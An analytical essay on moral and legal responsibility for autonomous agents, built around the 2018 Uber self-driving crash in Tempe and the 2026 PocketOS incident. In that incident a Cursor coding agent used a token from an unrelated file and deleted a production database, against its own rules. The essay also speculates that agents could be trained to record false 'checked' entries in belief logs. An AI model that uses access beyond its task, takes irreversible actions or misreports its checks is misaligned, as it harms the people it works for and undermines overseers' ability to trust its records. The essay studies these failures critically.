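The investigators' measurements are enough to estimate what the discarded history implied. Herzberg set out from the median, on the car's left. She had to cross about 20 feet of road where turning lanes were forming, then the left lane and the car's lane, which were each 13.6 feet wide. She was about 10 feet from the median when the car first detected her. She had just entered the left lane 3.9 seconds before the impact, so she had covered about 10 feet in 1.7 seconds, or 5.9 feet per second, which is a brisk walk. The car was then 243 feet from the point of impact and travelling at 44.8 mph, or 65.7 feet per second.

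time until she reaches the car's lane = 13.6 / 5.9 = 2.3 seconds

time until the car reaches her path = 243 / 65.7 = 3.7 seconds

distance she walks in that time = 3.7 × 5.9 = 21.8 feet

When the car arrived, she would be 21.8 − 13.6 = 8.2 feet into its lane, close to the middle. The estimate is crude, but it is consistent with the log. It puts her entering the lane 1.6 seconds before the impact, and she was logged as partly in the car's path at 1.5 seconds. The software limited how hard the car could brake and how quickly braking could increase. Even within those limits, a car at this speed needs only about 140 feet to stop.

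Even a modest chance of a collision would have been a reason to slow down, although Herzberg might have stopped to let the car pass. The car had no such reason while it treated her as an object standing still in another lane or travelling along it.

Keeping the history might not have been enough. During the brief periods when a label stayed the same, the software used the little history it had but still predicted that she would follow the left lane, because it assigned that goal to vehicles and bicycles there. So the software discarded good evidence, and its assumption about her goal overrode the evidence that remained.

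### The second without braking

By 1.2 seconds before the impact, the software had calculated that a bicycle was directly in the car's path, and it was too late to steer around it. Avoiding a collision now required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, about 0.7 times the acceleration due to gravity. The software classed this as an emergency, in which it was designed to hold off braking for one second. The delay gave the software time to check that the danger was real and look for another path, or the operator time to take over. The software did not alert the operator when the delay began, and the car travelled about 60 feet during that second.

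When the second was up, the software would brake to its limit only if that could prevent the collision entirely. It couldn't, so 0.2 seconds before the impact the car sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. Vasquez took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

Uber told the NTSB that it had added the delay because of false alarms, which could make the car brake or swerve violently when it didn't need to. That was a sensible worry about software whose beliefs changed this often. But it also means Uber knew those beliefs were unreliable, and its main safeguard was a person who couldn't see them.

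The car, a Volvo, came with its own emergency braking system. Uber had it switch off whenever the self-driving software was in control, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system on, using 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the real system might have done somewhat worse.

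### What the operator could see

A tablet on the centre console displayed the car's movement along its route. Vasquez could use it to note unusual events, but in the last 19 minutes of the trip it showed nothing that required a response. The car did not alert her when it first detected Herzberg or when the labels began to change.

A few months earlier, a colleague beside her might have noticed. According to Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022), Uber used to put two people in each car. The one in the driver's seat called out things like cyclists and stop signs, and the other confirmed on a laptop that the system had detected them. In effect, they were continually comparing the car's beliefs with the road. In autumn 2017, Uber switched to one operator per car. It told Wired that cost was not a factor, and told the NTSB that the new tablet had made the second person's job simple enough to combine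 with the first and that the change allowed it to run more cars.

Investigators could see far more after the crash than Vasquez could before it, because Uber provided a playback of the sensor data from which they reconstructed the sequence of labels and predictions. Uber then changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions when the label changed and to allow for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. It also removed the one-second delay, let the car brake hard even if that would only make a collision less severe, and left Volvo's emergency braking switched on.

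When Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through software from September 2018, the program identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the impact, at a distance of about 290 feet. It predicted that she would cross the car's path and began to brake with more than 4 seconds left. The sensors had therefore collected enough information for software to do this. But the new version differed in many ways, so the test doesn't show that the rule about tracking history would have saved her by itself.

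### Who answered for the crash

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automated system, because her personal phone had distracted her throughout the trip. The phone was streaming a television show. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. She looked down about 6 seconds before the impact and up again about 1 second before it. An attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding in time to prevent the crash.

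The NTSB also found that Uber had contributed to the crash by assessing risks inadequately, supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about automation complacency, people's tendency to stop paying close attention to a machine that usually works. The other contributing factors it named were Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk, possibly because drugs had impaired her judgement, and lax oversight by Arizona's transport department.

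Visual Expert, a website about human factors in accidents, objects that the conclusion about Vasquez contradicts the NTSB's own analysis. The objection has some merit, because the NTSB had reviewed research showing that people are very poor at watching automation for failures and get worse as failures become rarer. If most operators would sooner or later look away, the lapse is partly due to the job. However, Vasquez was streaming a show, which goes well beyond letting one's attention drift, and the NTSB called one 26.5-second look at the console a clear example of deliberate distraction.

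Prosecutors charged only Vasquez. The attorney of a nearby county took the case because the local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber, and wrote in March 2019 that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. The letter gave no reasons, but recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat "would or should have seen" (Polk, 2019). A grand jury later indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (NHPR, *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, 2023).

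The plea left some facts in dispute. Vasquez's lawyers said that the show was playing on the passenger seat, and that she was looking at a work phone with a messaging program for Uber employees. They also said that Uber should share the blame, because it had put her in the car alone. The prosecutor replied that she "had one job and one job only", which was to watch the road. Uber itself reached settlements with Herzberg's family. (The law on civil claims is a separate matter.)

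### Knowledge and control

Philosophers usually hold a person blameworthy for a harm only if the person meets two conditions, which go back to Aristotle. The control condition requires that the person could have prevented the harm. The knowledge condition requires that the person knew, or should have known, that their conduct might lead to it. It includes what the person should have known because people could otherwise escape blame by choosing to stay ignorant.

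Vasquez met both conditions to a degree. She knew that Uber forbade operators to use phones, and she could have watched the road. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* asks whether it is reasonable to expect anyone in her place to respond instantly. It is unreasonable to expect that after an alert 0.2 seconds before a crash, but her job was to watch continuously, and someone doing that would have had ten times as long to respond. She is less to blame, though, because she had to watch alone for hours on a route she had already completed more than 70 times.

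The company knew a lot about the risks. Its test cars had travelled the route about 50,000 times, and its operators regularly encountered people crossing away from crosswalks. It used motorised dummies on a closed course to train operators to expect such people, but its software did not allow for them. It had caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule in less than a year, yet it rarely checked video from the cameras pointed at them.

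Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving truck programme, warned executives by email that the cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage" (Fortune, 2018). Miller wrote that a car was damaged nearly every other day in February. According to Smart Cities Dive, Miller also complained that several accidents had not been investigated promptly. Wired reports that Miller urged the company to put a second operator back in each car. Uber's records list only 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode over 18 months, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car. The two accounts may cover different kinds of incident, since Miller blamed operators as well as software.

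Finding one person at Uber who met both conditions is harder. An engineer who wrote the rule about changed labels may have assumed that two alert people would be in the car. A manager who removed the second person may never have heard of the rule. Each decision looks less reckless on its own, and only someone who knew about both could have seen the danger. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. It is a good reason to blame the company as well as individuals, because a company can appoint someone to consider such decisions together. At the time of the crash, Uber's self-driving division had no safety department or dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations had those duties but no experience in safety management.

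### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the computer scientist and philosopher Andreas Matthias argues that some machines would leave nobody to blame. On the traditional view, a machine's manufacturer or operator is responsible for what it does, which is fair as long as they can predict and control its behaviour. But a machine that learns follows rules that nobody wrote and that may change with its experience, so in principle its makers can't predict what it will do. Matthias concludes that holding them responsible would be unfair. Society must then either give up such machines, which Matthias thinks is unrealistic, or accept a responsibility gap, where it seems that no person can fairly be held responsible for a harm.

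Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007. Suppose such a weapon decides by itself to attack soldiers who have surrendered. The programmers didn't choose the target and couldn't foresee the choice. The commander who sent the weapon didn't control it either. We can't sensibly punish the machine, because it can't suffer. Sparrow thought that fighting a war justly requires someone to answer for such deaths, so using these weapons would be wrong.

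In Tempe, the argument mostly fails. People designed the software to ignore an object's history when its label changed, and they could have worked out what would happen to an object whose label changed often. They also chose the one-second delay and did not account for pedestrians who cross away from crosswalks. The labels are a better candidate for a gap, since systems of this kind usually learn to recognise objects from examples. Nobody could have predicted that the car would label this woman a vehicle, then unknown, then a bicycle. But anyone who builds such a system knows that it will mislabel some things, and the NTSB likewise said that developers must anticipate such errors and add safeguards.

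Now suppose that nobody had written the rule. The delivery robot's language model might have learned in training to ignore an object's past positions once it reclassifies the object. An engineer reading the weights wouldn't find this rule, and the robot might behave well for months before it rolled into somebody's path. Matthias had this kind of machine in mind.

Even here, the robot's makers would know a good deal. Park and colleagues found that some language models almost always abandon a correct answer when they lose one of two reasons for it, and Wang, Leong and colleagues found agents that ignore what is in front of them. A company that builds a robot around a language model in 2026 can read these results and run similar tests on its own robot. If it doesn't, it still should have known about the danger.

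Matthias could reply that blame for a particular harm requires knowing how a machine will fail, not just that it sometimes will. But we generally blame the owner of a dog that bites for letting it run loose in a playground, even though the owner can't predict whom it will bite or when. The reply works better for failures that no reasonable amount of testing would have revealed. Perhaps nobody deserves blame for those, just as nobody may deserve blame for a rare side effect of a carefully tested drug. So there probably are responsibility gaps, but they are much narrower than the whole class of machines that learn, and their size depends on how much testing we can reasonably demand.

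Medsker and Virmani (2026) argue in *The accountability vacuum* that no single person fully controls the actions of today's AI agents, which arise from training data, goals, design choices and current inputs. But they also argue that calling a system "autonomous" hides the people who chose its goals, its permissions and where to use it. The second argument seems more useful after an accident, because it gives investigators a list of decisions to examine. For the robot, investigators would ask who tested it among moving people, who read the results and who let it out of the laboratory.

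### Is there a gap at all?

Several philosophers either deny that there is a responsibility gap or welcome it. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Tigard (2020) denies that technology creates one. He argues that holding people responsible is a flexible practice that can adapt to new kinds of machine. It includes blaming people, but also asking for their reasons and demanding that they put things right. The last two were possible in the Uber case, where the NTSB asked why the software delayed braking, got an answer, and recommended changes. But a flexible practice can also hold the wrong person responsible. Even if we can always find someone to hold responsible, we still need to know whether we can do so fairly.

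Kiener (2024) argues that AI produces an abundance of responsibility, with many people responsible for the same harm. This describes Tempe well. The vice chair of the NTSB said much the same when the agency discussed its findings, according to Wired. The problem with such an abundance is that everyone can blame someone else. One answer is that blame is not a fixed amount to divide up. Even if Uber's engineers were to blame for their rule, Vasquez would be no less to blame for looking away, and her looking away would not reduce their blame.

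Danaher, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, accepts that responsibility gaps exist and thinks some of them are good. When every option wrongs someone, leaving the choice to a machine can spare people the heavy burden of responsibility. The one-second delay did involve a hard choice between needless emergency stops and late ones, but people made that choice and wrote it into the software, so the machine spared nobody from responsibility for it. The rule about tracking history involved no tragic choice, since Uber found a better rule within months.

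Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argue that "the responsibility gap" is really four problems, which can have causes other than machine learning:

- **Culpability gap:** nobody may deserve blame for a harm that an AI system helped to cause.
- **Moral accountability gap:** the people involved may be unable to explain to others what they did and why.
- **Public accountability gap:** citizens may be unable to get an explanation from the institutions that act on their behalf.
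- **Active responsibility gap:** the people who build and use a system may not recognise their duty to prevent harm, or may lack the means or the motivation to fulfil it.

This division explains why the Tempe crash can seem to involve a responsibility gap even though there are plenty of people to blame. Vasquez could not have told Herzberg's family why the car failed to brake, because she didn't know. The public had to wait 20 months for the NTSB's full account. Arizona had not required Uber to apply for permission to test, so no state official had approved its safeguards. The fourth failure, and the most serious, was that nobody at Uber had the job of thinking about how the company's decisions would combine. None of these failures required a machine that learns, and better rules for assigning blame after a crash would not have fixed them.

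### Meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's preferred remedy is to design systems, including the people and institutions around them, for meaningful human control, a phrase that comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven had earlier set two conditions for such control. The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the reasons that matter to the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. Under the tracing condition, what the system does must be traceable to at least one person who understands it and accepts responsibility for it.

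Having a person at the wheel satisfies neither condition. The test car failed the first because it did not respond to someone walking into its path, a fact that mattered to everyone concerned. It came closer to the second. Vasquez had accepted responsibility for intervening, and her training had covered the system's limitations, but she couldn't tell how the car was classifying Herzberg. The engineers could have found out from the logs, but they weren't in the car. Uber had divided understanding and responsibility between different people and gave them no way to combine the two in time for Vasquez to intervene.

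A company could, however, satisfy the tracing condition on paper by training an operator thoroughly and having the operator sign a form. The condition should also require that the person has a realistic chance to act on what they understand. Otherwise, the condition would make it easier to blame the person with the least power.

### Blame and the nearest person

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame when an automated system fails, even though the operator had little control over what happened. The crumple zone of a car absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the operator can similarly absorb the blame and protect the technology and its makers.

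Much of what happened after the crash fits this description. Wired reports that three days later, Uber's representatives told police and federal investigators that the car had recognised Herzberg but done nothing to avoid her, and that avoiding her was Vasquez's job. A technical manager later phoned the detective in charge, worried that Vasquez would take too much of the blame. Vasquez was the only person prosecutors charged, although the NTSB had found faults throughout the company.

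But Elish's idea applies best to operators who do what they can with a machine that gives them no chance to prevent an accident. Vasquez had time to intervene, and several of her former colleagues were angry that she hadn't. Calling her only a crumple zone would excuse too much. It seems fairer to say that she deserved blame for looking away, and that the people who built and ran the system escaped blame they also deserved. The NTSB's findings support both claims.

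People could easily have made a similar mistake about a more careful operator. Suppose that Vasquez had been watching the road and had seen Herzberg 3.9 seconds before the impact. She would still have had to decide whether the car was about to brake. Uber expected its operators to step in only when a collision was imminent. Popular Science's *The role of humans in self-driving cars is even more complicated* pointed out that it was unclear, at least to the public, exactly when a driver should take over. To stop in time, Vasquez would have had to brake hard within 1.9 seconds. An operator who waited two seconds for the car to react would have hit Herzberg while doing the job conscientiously, and would probably have faced the same accusation.

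### What should each of them have known?

What people should have known depends partly on what they could find out, so access to an agent's beliefs affects who is to blame. This access matters most for people who have time to use it.

A full display of the car's beliefs would have been nearly useless to an operator, because the labels changed several times in about a second and reading them would have meant looking away from the road. A simple alert could have worked. If one had sounded at the second change of label, 4.2 seconds before the impact, Vasquez would have had about two seconds to look up and start braking hard. If labels often changed for harmless objects, operators would learn to ignore the alert. But if the alert were reliable, an operator who failed to respond would be much more clearly to blame, because she would know that the car had not settled on a label.

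Uber's engineers had more than a year of recorded trips. They could have searched the logs for moving objects whose labels changed and checked what the software predicted next, without knowing anything about Herzberg or that road. Ignorance is a weak excuse for the engineers, since they could have read the software's beliefs, but a fairly good one for the operator as far as the labels are concerned. Herzberg had the best excuse, because she could see the car's headlights but had no sign that its software did not account for people crossing there.

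When an agent is learned, its beliefs are harder to access and people's excuses are harder to judge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that the more complex a system is, the harder it is to assign responsibility for what went wrong. The Tempe car's log recorded the labels that its software actually used. A language model's chain of thought and a probe's reading are less dependable records. Suppose a probe gave "The path is clear" a high score just before the delivery robot hit someone. The reading could be wrong, so it would not show that a technician who saw it should have stopped the robot.

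But developers choose much of this opacity. They can build an agent that acts on a readable record of its beliefs, or one like LAMB, whose beliefs nobody can read. If a company picks the second design for a robot among people and then says it couldn't have known what the robot believed, it is relying on ignorance it chose. That defense might still be acceptable if the unreadable design were much safer overall, but the company would have to show this by testing how the robot revises its beliefs when people move, doors open and earlier readings turn out to be wrong.

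Good records make it easier to show what a company should have known, so a company that fears blame has a reason to keep fewer of them. Uber's log made it possible to find and correct the faulty rule, but it also provided the best evidence against the company's design. Rather than blame only the companies that kept good records, it would be better to treat a missing record as a fault in itself, at least when the agent can kill someone and the record would have been easy to keep.

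## Who is legally liable for what an agent does?

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental businesses. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The deletion injured nobody, and PocketOS had its data back by that Sunday. But four companies had a part in it, and two of them soon published accounts, so it is a good case for examining how the law applies.

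### What the agent took to be true

According to PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the software for testing changes before customers see them, when it ran into a credential that didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's software. The deletion required a token, which works like a password, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains. The agent sent Railway a single command, and Railway's server deleted the volume in nine seconds without asking for confirmation. The volume held the production database, the one customers were using.

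Crane then asked the agent why it had done this. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. It had not checked whether other environments used the same volume, and it had not read Railway's documentation. It also quoted a rule against destructive commands that the user hasn't requested, and said it had broken it. (The quoted rule is about commands for git, a program that tracks versions of code, so a lawyer could argue that it didn't cover databases.)

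Crane calls this a confession. The explanation fits the facts, but the agent wrote it after the deletion, in answer to a question that made clear something had gone wrong. A model that can read its own command could write the same explanation whether or not such a guess had led to the command. Neither Crane's post nor Railway's account includes any reasoning from before the deletion. The command is firmer evidence because it shows what the agent did and to which volume, but it doesn't show which environment the agent thought the volume belonged to.

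If the explanation is right, the agent's mistake was to treat an assumption as a fact and never look for contrary evidence, not to mishandle evidence it had. Suppose the agent was 99% sure that only staging used the volume. Suppose also that deleting the volume would save ten minutes, and that losing the production database would mean 30 hours of emergency work. The average gain is 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 minutes and the average loss is 0.01 × 1,800 = 18 minutes. Even at 99%, the agent should have left the volume alone or taken a minute to check.

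Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirms the command but disputes Crane's claim that every Railway token gives full access. Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that Railway didn't make it obvious which kind to choose. Anyone who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the same request from a program deleted the volume immediately. Railway has since applied the 48-hour window to programs' requests too.

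Crane was also wrong about the backups. The post says that they went with the volume and that the newest surviving copy was three months old, but Railway had other copies elsewhere. Its chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that the company restored the data 30 minutes after connecting with Crane (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*). The remaining loss was mostly a weekend of disruption, when the rental businesses had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings.

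Those businesses might sue PocketOS, and PocketOS might sue Cursor, Anthropic or Railway. The outcome would depend heavily on their contracts, which may limit what anyone can claim.

### No blaming the machine in California

When a plaintiff claims that an AI system caused harm, California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used the system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. They may still use any other defence, including evidence about causation, what they could have foreseen and the fault of others.

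In a California case over the deletion, Cursor and Anthropic would not be allowed to argue against PocketOS that the agent acted on its own, and PocketOS would not be allowed to argue this against its customers. The section probably doesn't restrict Railway, which neither built nor ran the agent. Even if it did, it allows the argument that the customer was at fault, which is mainly what Cooper's description of a "rogue customer AI" with a powerful token claims.

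California's AB 316 doesn't give anyone a new right to sue. *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the state Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill for legislators, notes that plaintiffs must still prove every element of their case. It also found no defendant who had won by blaming an autonomous AI. Air Canada had tried a defense of this kind. In 2022 its chatbot told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, to book a full-fare flight to a funeral and claim the discount afterwards, although the airline's policy required the request before the flight. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity and that Moffatt should have followed its link to the correct policy. A Canadian tribunal rejected both arguments and ordered the airline to pay $812.02.

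Business groups feared that the California bill would exclude all evidence about how an AI system had behaved. The enacted text addresses this by listing the arguments developers can still make, but one of them, that the harm was unforeseeable, restores much of the responsibility gap. A developer can't defend itself by blaming the agent, but it can still argue that no reasonable company would have foreseen an agent searching unrelated files for a token.

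Cursor would find that hard to argue if Crane's list of earlier incidents is accurate. According to the list, a member of Cursor's team acknowledged a critical bug in December 2025 after an agent had deleted files despite an instruction to stop. But Cursor could use the same list to argue that PocketOS should also have expected trouble and kept powerful tokens out of the agent's reach. Crane answers that PocketOS did not know how powerful this token was.

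### A defective product in Europe

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) treats software as a product. It covers products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026, while older ones stay under the 1985 directive. According to DataGuidance's *EU* summary, a recital in the new directive says that the developer of an AI system should count as its manufacturer. The claimant must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless.

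Neither PocketOS nor the rental businesses could have claimed under the directive, even if the deletion had happened in Europe in 2027, because only natural persons can claim for damage and the directive excludes data used for professional purposes. Crane's list also includes a person who lost a dissertation and personal files after asking Cursor to find duplicate articles. The directive protects data like the personal files, but the two sides might dispute whether the dissertation was for professional use.

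The delivery robot is a better fit. Suppose a company sells it in Germany in 2027, and it runs into a visitor because it still believes the corridor is empty. The visitor's injury clearly qualifies. The robot is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and the court must consider, among other things, how any ability to keep learning affects the robot. One false belief is probably not a defect, since nobody expects a robot never to misjudge a corridor, but a robot that keeps the belief while its camera shows the visitor standing there is much more likely to be defective.

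Suppose the robot learned this habit three months after the sale. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose later. It can't do so if the defect comes from software or a missing safety update within its control, and it has control as long as it can supply updates. The directive doesn't mention memory files, so courts will have to decide whether a false note the robot wrote for itself is a software defect or merely bad data in a sound product. It seems more like a defect if the robot had no working way to correct the note.

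The manufacturer has another defence if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. This defence is close to Matthias's argument that nobody can foresee what a learning machine will do. But the test is objective, and it includes knowledge that emerges while the manufacturer still controls the product. The published experiments on agents that ignore their observations would therefore count against a robot maker even if nobody there had read them. Member states may keep existing rules that deny manufacturers this defence, or add new ones for particular kinds of product.

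The visitor doesn't have the robot's records. Once the claim is plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence that it has, with protection for trade secrets and, if the cost is reasonable, in a form that is easy to understand. The directive also lets the visitor rely on presumptions, which the manufacturer may rebut:

- The court presumes a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage.
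- It presumes that the defect caused the damage if the damage is typical of such a defect.
- It presumes either or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove, even after disclosure, and the visitor shows that they are likely.

The last presumption matters most for an agent like LAMB, whose beliefs are lists of numbers. Its manufacturer could hand over every number and the visitor would learn nothing. Choosing an unreadable design is therefore a legal risk for the manufacturer, because the court could presume a defect and the manufacturer would have to rebut that presumption using beliefs it can't read either.

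The legal position of a company that records nothing is less certain. The duty to disclose covers only evidence at the company's disposal, so it may have nothing to withhold. The visitor would then have to argue that the missing record makes the proof so difficult.

### Duties to keep logs

*Article 12* of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. The appliedAI Institute describes the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the systems. Deployers must also report serious incidents. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee, override and stop them.

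None of this applies yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the start date for stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. These include systems used in hiring, education and credit decisions. For AI inside products that already fall under EU safety law, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The delivery robot might belong to the second group, if its AI counts as a safety component of a machine. A coding agent that works on car rental software doesn't obviously belong to either group.

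Article 12 also requires logs of events rather than beliefs. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are not enough where people and AI systems work together, because many failures come from confusion over who was supposed to do or check what. In the PocketOS case, such a log would contain the undisputed command to delete the volume but could easily leave out the agent's guess about staging.

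The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is much shorter than the three years that the product liability directive gives an injured person to sue, counted from when they knew or should have known of the damage, the defect and who is liable. The Act also requires the period to suit the system's purpose, so a regulator could demand longer. But a company that deletes its logs in the seventh month may have broken no rule, and the injured person might not have hired a lawyer by then.

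### When the agent's belief is published

A regional court in Munich ruled on 28 May 2026 that Google is directly liable for false statements in its AI Overviews, the summaries it shows with search results. One summary had wrongly described a publisher as running subscription scams (Vetrugno, 2026, *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*). According to the marketing news site PPC Land, the court's interim order forbids Google to repeat the false claims about two publishing companies, and Google faces fines of up to €250,000 per violation.

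Google had long been partly protected from liability for its search results in Germany. The court gave three reasons for not extending that protection to the summaries: they are in Google's own words, they included claims that none of the sources made, and treating them as search results would leave victims without a remedy. According to the security association ASIS, the court also found that a warning to check the answers did not protect Google, which said it would appeal.

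The ruling wouldn't help PocketOS, because it concerns false statements about someone, not a destructive act. But its second reason is about how a system forms beliefs. A truth maintenance system stores the support for each statement, so it could have detected before publication that no source backed the claim about scams. Google could then have withheld the summary. If Google had published it anyway, that record would have been strong evidence for the publishers.

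### Employee or tool?

In *AI and Liability*, Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) use the Munich ruling to argue more generally that the law should treat an AI agent as the agent of whoever deploys it. A company is liable for the errors of people it hires to write summaries, and it is bound by contracts its human agents sign in its name. If it weren't liable for AI systems doing the same work, it would have a reason to use them even where they made more mistakes than people.

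Under this rule, PocketOS would be liable to the rental businesses as if an employee had deleted the database. That seems right, because the businesses didn't choose the agent, couldn't inspect its permissions and dealt only with PocketOS.

The rule is less convincing as a way to divide liability between PocketOS and its suppliers. PocketOS deployed the agent, but it didn't train the model, and by Crane's account it gave the agent explicit safety rules. An employer can interview a job applicant, and an employee who wipes a database risks their career, but an AI agent has no career to lose and no money to pay damages. Treating it as an employee therefore leaves PocketOS with the whole loss unless contract or product law shifts it. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, distinguishes the developer, who sets an agent's defaults, from the deployer, who gives it access, and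 the user, who makes the request. Asking only whose agent it was identifies just one of these three parties.

Another objection to full liability is its cost. Schneier calculates that if Google's summaries are wrong about 10% of the time, more than five trillion searches a year would produce 16,000 false summaries every second. This assumes every search produces a summary, so the real figure is presumably lower, but full liability could still make such a service too expensive to run. Schneier thinks it would be good if this pressured Google to make errors extremely rare. The same pressure is less clearly good for a small business that cannot improve the model it uses or pay for the model's mistakes.

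Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), argued at a Reuters event on 25 September 2026 that talking about AI agents as if they were human helps companies avoid liability for what they caused. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* quotes Ferguson's analogy that when a tool does what someone tells it to do, nobody asks what to do about the tool. Ferguson also said that where AI companies had claimed a system escaped their control, the audit trails showed it doing what they had told it to do.

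The deletion at PocketOS doesn't match that description, since nobody told the agent to delete anything. Brinsa answers that the agent broke its written rules but never exceeded the access people had given it. This argument works against PocketOS and Railway, which between them created a token with far too much power and left it in a file. It is weaker against Cursor, whose agent searched for a token.

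Ferguson's remarks suggest where the FTC may act, though they are not law. On 30 September an official announced an inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI labs, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers*. The FTC can sue companies over unfair or deceptive practices, so in a case like PocketOS's it could ask whether the vendor's advertising was true. Crane quotes Cursor's documentation as describing guardrails that can stop commands from destroying production environments. If that description misled customers, the FTC could sue without deciding whether the agent was more like an employee or a hammer.

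Criminal law is harder to apply. According to Zweifel-Keegan, Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that US hacking law is poorly suited to AI agents because it requires a person to access a computer intentionally. The PocketOS agent used a token for a purpose its owner never had in mind, but no person intended the agent to do so.

Under agency law, courts often treat a company as knowing what its employees learned in the course of their work. If an AI agent counted as an employee for this purpose, the company might be treated as knowing whatever its robot believed. If the robot's memory contained the line "Visitors often stand behind this door", that could show that the company knew of the danger, even if no person there had read it. This seems fair if the note sat in a readable file for six months, but harsh if the robot wrote it a second before an accident. Extending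 the rule to activations would be a mistake while probe readings leave so much doubt about what the agent believes.

### What a belief record would prove

Suppose the PocketOS agent had kept an explicit belief state and written an entry just before it deleted the volume. The entry could have helped different sides of a liability dispute, depending on its contents.

| Entry before the deletion | Likely effect |
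|---|---|
| "Only staging uses this volume. Not checked." | Helps PocketOS against Cursor, whose agent acted on what it had marked as a guess |
| "Production may also use this volume." | Helps PocketOS more, because the agent went ahead despite a risk it had identified |
| "Railway lists this volume under staging only." | Helps Cursor, because a careful engineer might have made the same mistake |
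| "The user asked for this deletion." | Depends on the conversation log, which would show whether it was true |

An entry is good evidence only if the agent acted on it. An expert could test this by restoring the agent to its state before the deletion, changing the entry and running the agent again several times. But the expert would need the same version of the model and a copy of everything that was in the agent's context, which perhaps only the vendor could supply.

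Control over the evidence is already uneven in the published accounts. Crane had the record of the conversation with the agent and chose what to post. Railway had its own record of the request, so each side could check the other's account of the command. No outsider could check the agent's account of its belief this way.

Zweifel-Keegan thinks companies will need tamper-proof logs of who authorised each task, what permissions the agent had and what limits applied. Such logs would be useful, but they mostly record people's decisions. In this case, they would show that PocketOS had left a powerful token where the agent could find it, but not why the agent used it. A vendor that keeps such logs but no record of the agent's beliefs will tend to have better evidence against its customers than they have against it.

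If courts come to rely on belief records, developers will have a reason to make their agents look careful in them. They could train an agent to write "checked" before every risky command, whether or not it had checked anything. Each such entry should therefore point to an event that another party recorded. For example, the entry "Checked that only staging uses this volume" should match a query in Railway's log from a few seconds before the deletion. The customer should also receive a copy of each entry as the agent writes it, because a vendor that holds the only copy can decide how long to keep it.
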